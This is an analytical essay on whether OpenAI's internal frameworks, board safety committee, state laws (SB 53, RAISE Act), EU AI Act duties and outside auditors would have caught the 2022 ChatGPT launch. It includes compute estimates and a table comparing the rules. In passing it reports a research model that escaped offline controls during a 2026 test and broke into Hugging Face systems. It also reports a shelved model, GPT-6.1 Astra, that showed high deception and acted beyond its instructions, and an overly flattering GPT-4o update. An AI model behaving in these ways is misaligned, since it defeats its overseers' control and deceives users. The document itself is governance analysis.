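Another trigger in the framework comes closer to covering ChatGPT. It applies when OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys an existing model, such as by adding an important new feature, and the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. A free chat page for the whole public is surely a significant change. But the reports are about severe harm, and a chat page would have added little to GPT-3.5's ability to cause any, so a reviewer could have approved it quickly.

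Even that would have improved on 2022 in one respect, because it would have produced a dated document with someone's recommendation. OpenAI also publishes its findings with each frontier model release. Its examples include Operator and deep research, which customers know as products rather than models. But both used newly trained models, so they don't show how OpenAI would treat a new interface for an existing model.

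A change in 2025 made the framework less likely to cover a launch like ChatGPT. The first version tracked persuasion among other risks, but Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Of all the capabilities OpenAI has tracked, persuasion depended most on audience size, because persuasive text can do harm only if people read it.

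The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new version as more sensibly organised than the old one. But it says the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism is fair, because the policy lets leadership decide what counts as sufficient.

### The board committee and the attorneys general

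The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets its authority to oversee these decisions from a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware, the nonprofit's legal home, and California, where it operates, made that authority harder to take away. OpenAI was turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose, and each attorney general agreed not to object in return for commitments.

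The two sets of terms are nearly the same. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the signed agreement with California. The main points about releases are:

- The SSC stays a committee of the nonprofit, and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.
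- It can order changes to a release or halt it, even if the model is below OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money.
- The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend all the company's board meetings and receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety.

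The SSC's power to halt extends to "models or AI systems". ChatGPT was certainly a new system, though arguably not much of a new model, so the SSC could have stopped it without having to show that GPT-3.5 was dangerous.

However, the directors in 2022 already had the power to make Altman wait, but they didn't know there was a launch to stop. The attorneys general's terms address this problem less than they seem to, because Kolter's right to information depends mostly on what the company's directors receive. If management considered a release too small to mention to those directors, he would not necessarily hear about it either. The terms do not require OpenAI to notify the SSC of every public launch.

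The approval right has a similar weakness. It applies to actions "relating to safety and security", and someone has to decide whether a launch is one of those. The people who built ChatGPT thought its safety had been largely settled since GPT-3.5 was released to developers, so they might sincerely have decided that the launch was not.

The SSC seems to do more than the terms require. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, told LAist, a Los Angeles news site, that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for it. Kolter testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the SSC had often asked for more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that wants the nonprofit to keep control of OpenAI, quoted him and called this "some limited evidence" of oversight. His testimony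 is good evidence that a final review exists and that the committee sometimes uses it. The quoted passage does not name the models or explain which releases come to the committee.

Neither state gets advance notice of products. OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice of a change of control or mission, and advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. Senior company staff must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. On a two-week timetable, OpenAI could have decided to launch ChatGPT and released it between two of these meetings.

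### Three stages of review

OpenAI's newest policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives more weight to who will use a model. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, according to a summary on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The SAG may check decisions at any stage, and the SSC oversees them.

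OpenAI adopted the policy because of a security failure, not a product launch. In July 2026 a research model got around controls meant to keep it offline during a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Much of the policy is therefore about containing models during training. But OpenAI also requires more checks before public release, because the number and variety of users, tasks and settings then grow quickly and some users will try to do harm. For frontier models, it runs automated attacks on the safeguards and publishes a system card. It also sends the most capable models to outside testers. After release, OpenAI looks for abuse across many accounts at once.

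ChatGPT's builders left out a similar question about the audience in 2022. Under the 2026 policy, a reviewer would at least have a reason to ask whether the misuse-monitoring tool could cope.

Whether the review would have happened is less certain. The policy is for frontier models, and in November 2022 OpenAI's frontier model was GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had also already reached the last stage, because developers were using it through the API. An executive could have argued that OpenAI was not moving a model from one stage to another. Someone else could have replied that the chat version had new training and that only a few dozen testers outside the company had used it. The reply seems to me to fit the policy's purpose better, but the policy does not clearly settle the question.

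OpenAI also wants to introduce safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, called them an "aspirational north star" and said OpenAI was still working on a framework. The company wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. ChatGPT did go through reinforcement learning, but "frontier" refers to only the most advanced training, and the document would have covered the training rather than the website's launch.

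### A release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's recent decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a useful test of whether these procedures constrain what the company releases. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking for instructions.

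Stopping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra had a commercial cost. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only that month, so it still had a strong product.

The problems reported with GPT-6.1 Astra concerned its behavior rather than a new dangerous capability. That fits OpenAI's promise, made after an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, to let deception and unreliability block a launch. ChatGPT's builders had accepted its false answers because older models seemed slightly worse. It is unclear whether OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra against a fixed standard or, as with ChatGPT, against its predecessor.

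No published account names the person or body that made the decision. Jain explained it, but she may not have made it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the SAG would advise and leadership would decide, though the SSC could have insisted on stopping the release. Kolter testified months earlier, so this was not one of the two delays he described. As with ChatGPT, outsiders know more about the reasons for the decision than about who made it, even though OpenAI publicly discussed stopping this release.

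### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a different safety bill the year before (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025). The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to a summary by TensorFeed, an AI news site.

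A large developer has to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, and a report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and EU rules, describes a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until it has reduced that risk.

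SB 53 does not require a developer to get state permission or inform its directors before a launch. If the law had covered ChatGPT, the main result would have been a public safety report, which ChatGPT lacked. The law also protects whistleblowers, and OpenAI had no written whistleblower policy in 2022.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law and uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

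OpenAI would have failed the revenue test by a wide margin. Its goal for 2022 was $100 million, a fifth of the threshold.

### The compute threshold in numbers

The computing test can be worked out roughly from published figures. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

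6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, or about 320 times as much. OpenAI has never published how much computation it used to train GPT-3.5, so any comparison has to assume a figure. The table compares several assumed figures with California's threshold and with the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for models with "systemic risk".

| Assumed computing for GPT-3.5 | Operations | Share of California's threshold | Share of the EU's threshold |
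|---|---|---|---|
| Same as GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10 times GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10²⁴ | 3% | 32% |
| 32 times GPT-3 | 10²⁵ | 10% | 100% |
| 320 times GPT-3 | 10²⁶ | 100% | 1,000% |

If GPT-3.5 used ten times as much computing as GPT-3, which is a reasonable guess, it would have been far below California's threshold and well below Europe's. Even if it had used 100 times as much, it would have reached less than a third of California's threshold.

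California also counts the computing used in later training, but the chat training would hardly have changed the total. The two stages of instruction training for InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, according to OpenAI's 2022 paper.

Applying a 2025 threshold to a 2022 model is a little unfair, because legislators chose the threshold with newer models in mind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that even GPT-4 used only about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If California had passed the same law in early 2022, with a threshold just low enough to include GPT-3.5, OpenAI would have had to publish its report when it first offered the model to developers. In November, it would have needed another one only if the dialogue training made ChatGPT a "substantially modified" model. Whether it did is arguable, but the million people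 who signed up would not have affected the answer.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models, and GPT-3.5 would probably have fallen under the lower one. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, among other things. Even GPT-3, an earlier model, meets that test. At the lower level, a developer has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

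These duties begin when a developer first puts the model on the EU market, so for GPT-3.5 they would have begun with the API. OpenAI would probably have had more documentation by the time it launched ChatGPT, but adding a chat page would not have required a new review. The Act separately requires a chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, which was already clear with ChatGPT.

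The higher level is for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance in the EU, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk there. That duty would not have fallen on the nonprofit's directors.

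The Commission can also designate a model for the higher level if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, even if it doesn't qualify on computing. The criteria in the Act include the number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Under these rules, the Commission could have considered designating GPT-3.5 in early 2023 because of ChatGPT's popularity. But ChatGPT had no users before its launch on 30 November 2022, so the user criterion could not have required anything before then.

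OpenAI's own wording also leaves some room for interpretation. It commits to updating its safety report on a model covered by the EU rules if the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". Turning a developers' model into a public chatbot could plausibly count. For manipulation, OpenAI says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but monitoring would have offered little protection in late 2022, when the monitoring tool kept failing.

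The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

### Auditors and safety teams

OpenAI was also one of six companies that agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Until those standards exist, nobody can tell whether an auditor would examine a launch like ChatGPT's.

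OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors will work on site and talk with employees. An assessor who talked to staff in November 2022 might well have heard about "Chat with GPT-3.5". But assessors are useful for checking how well a company follows its rules, and in 2022 OpenAI may not have had any rule that the launch would have broken.

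### How the launch fares under each rule

| Rule | Trigger | Who outside management could stop a release | Would it have covered ChatGPT at launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preparedness Framework* | Dangerous capability, or a significant change in deployment | SSC | Perhaps, with a short review |
| Attorneys general's terms | SSC's own judgement | SSC | Yes, if the SSC knew about it |
| OpenAI's staged reviews | Moving a frontier model to the next stage | SSC | Unclear |
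| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties also depend on revenue | Nobody | No |
| EU, general-purpose models | About 10²³ operations and generating language | European Commission | Yes, but the duties would have begun with the API |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | European Commission | Probably not |
| White House accord | Standards still to come | Unknown | Unknown |

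None of these rules clearly requires management to tell the nonprofit's directors about a new public product built on an existing model. Notifying the board, which Altman could have done with just an email in 2022, is still largely left to OpenAI's internal practice.

### Whether rules should look at the audience

A good defense of these rules is that they exclude ChatGPT by design. Legislators and OpenAI wrote them to prevent disasters such as biological attacks, and GPT-3.5 could do little to help cause one. If regulators had to review every popular app, they would have less time for the models that might kill people. OpenAI has called for mandatory national regulation that is "capability-based". A company would naturally prefer rules that leave most of its product launches alone, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

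I think the reply succeeds as a defence of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it is less convincing for OpenAI's own board. The nonprofit's mission is that AI should benefit humanity, which is much broader than avoiding incidents with more than 50 deaths. A fault that harms each user only slightly can also do a lot of harm in total when a product has hundreds of millions of users, as the flattering GPT-4o update might have done if OpenAI had left it in place. OpenAI seems to accept some of this, since it supports SB 1119, a California bill to protect young people, alongside its proposals on dangerous capabilities.

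However, a rule based on a product's number of users would be hard to write. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as assessing risks before adding a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Even if a chatbot counts as one of these services, a new one has no users, so the duties would not apply at launch. A requirement to review any product expected to reach a million users would not have covered ChatGPT either, because OpenAI's staff mostly expected tens of thousands.

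A rule based on access would work better, because the company knows in advance how it will offer a product. OpenAI could require notice to the SSC whenever it opens a system to the general public for free or removes a waitlist. ChatGPT would have met that test regardless of OpenAI's forecast. Another option is to cap the number of accounts and review the product when it reaches the cap. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, so a cap of 100,000 would have forced a decision almost immediately. The reviewers would then have had real evidence of demand, and OpenAI would have had some time to fix its systems. OpenAI would have had to turn people away from a free demo, but it ended up doing that anyway when it ran out of capacity.

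Data protection law has no threshold for computing or capability, so the Italian regulator could investigate the launch of ChatGPT even though none of the newer AI laws would have stopped it. But data protection law protects personal data, and did not require OpenAI to consider how its competitors would react.

That reaction is also the main reason not to treat popular launches and catastrophic risk as separate subjects. If Toner and her co-authors were right that ChatGPT weakened safety reviews at other companies, the launch may have increased the risk from later and more dangerous models, even though GPT-3.5 itself was fairly harmless. Legislators would probably struggle to quantify that added risk.
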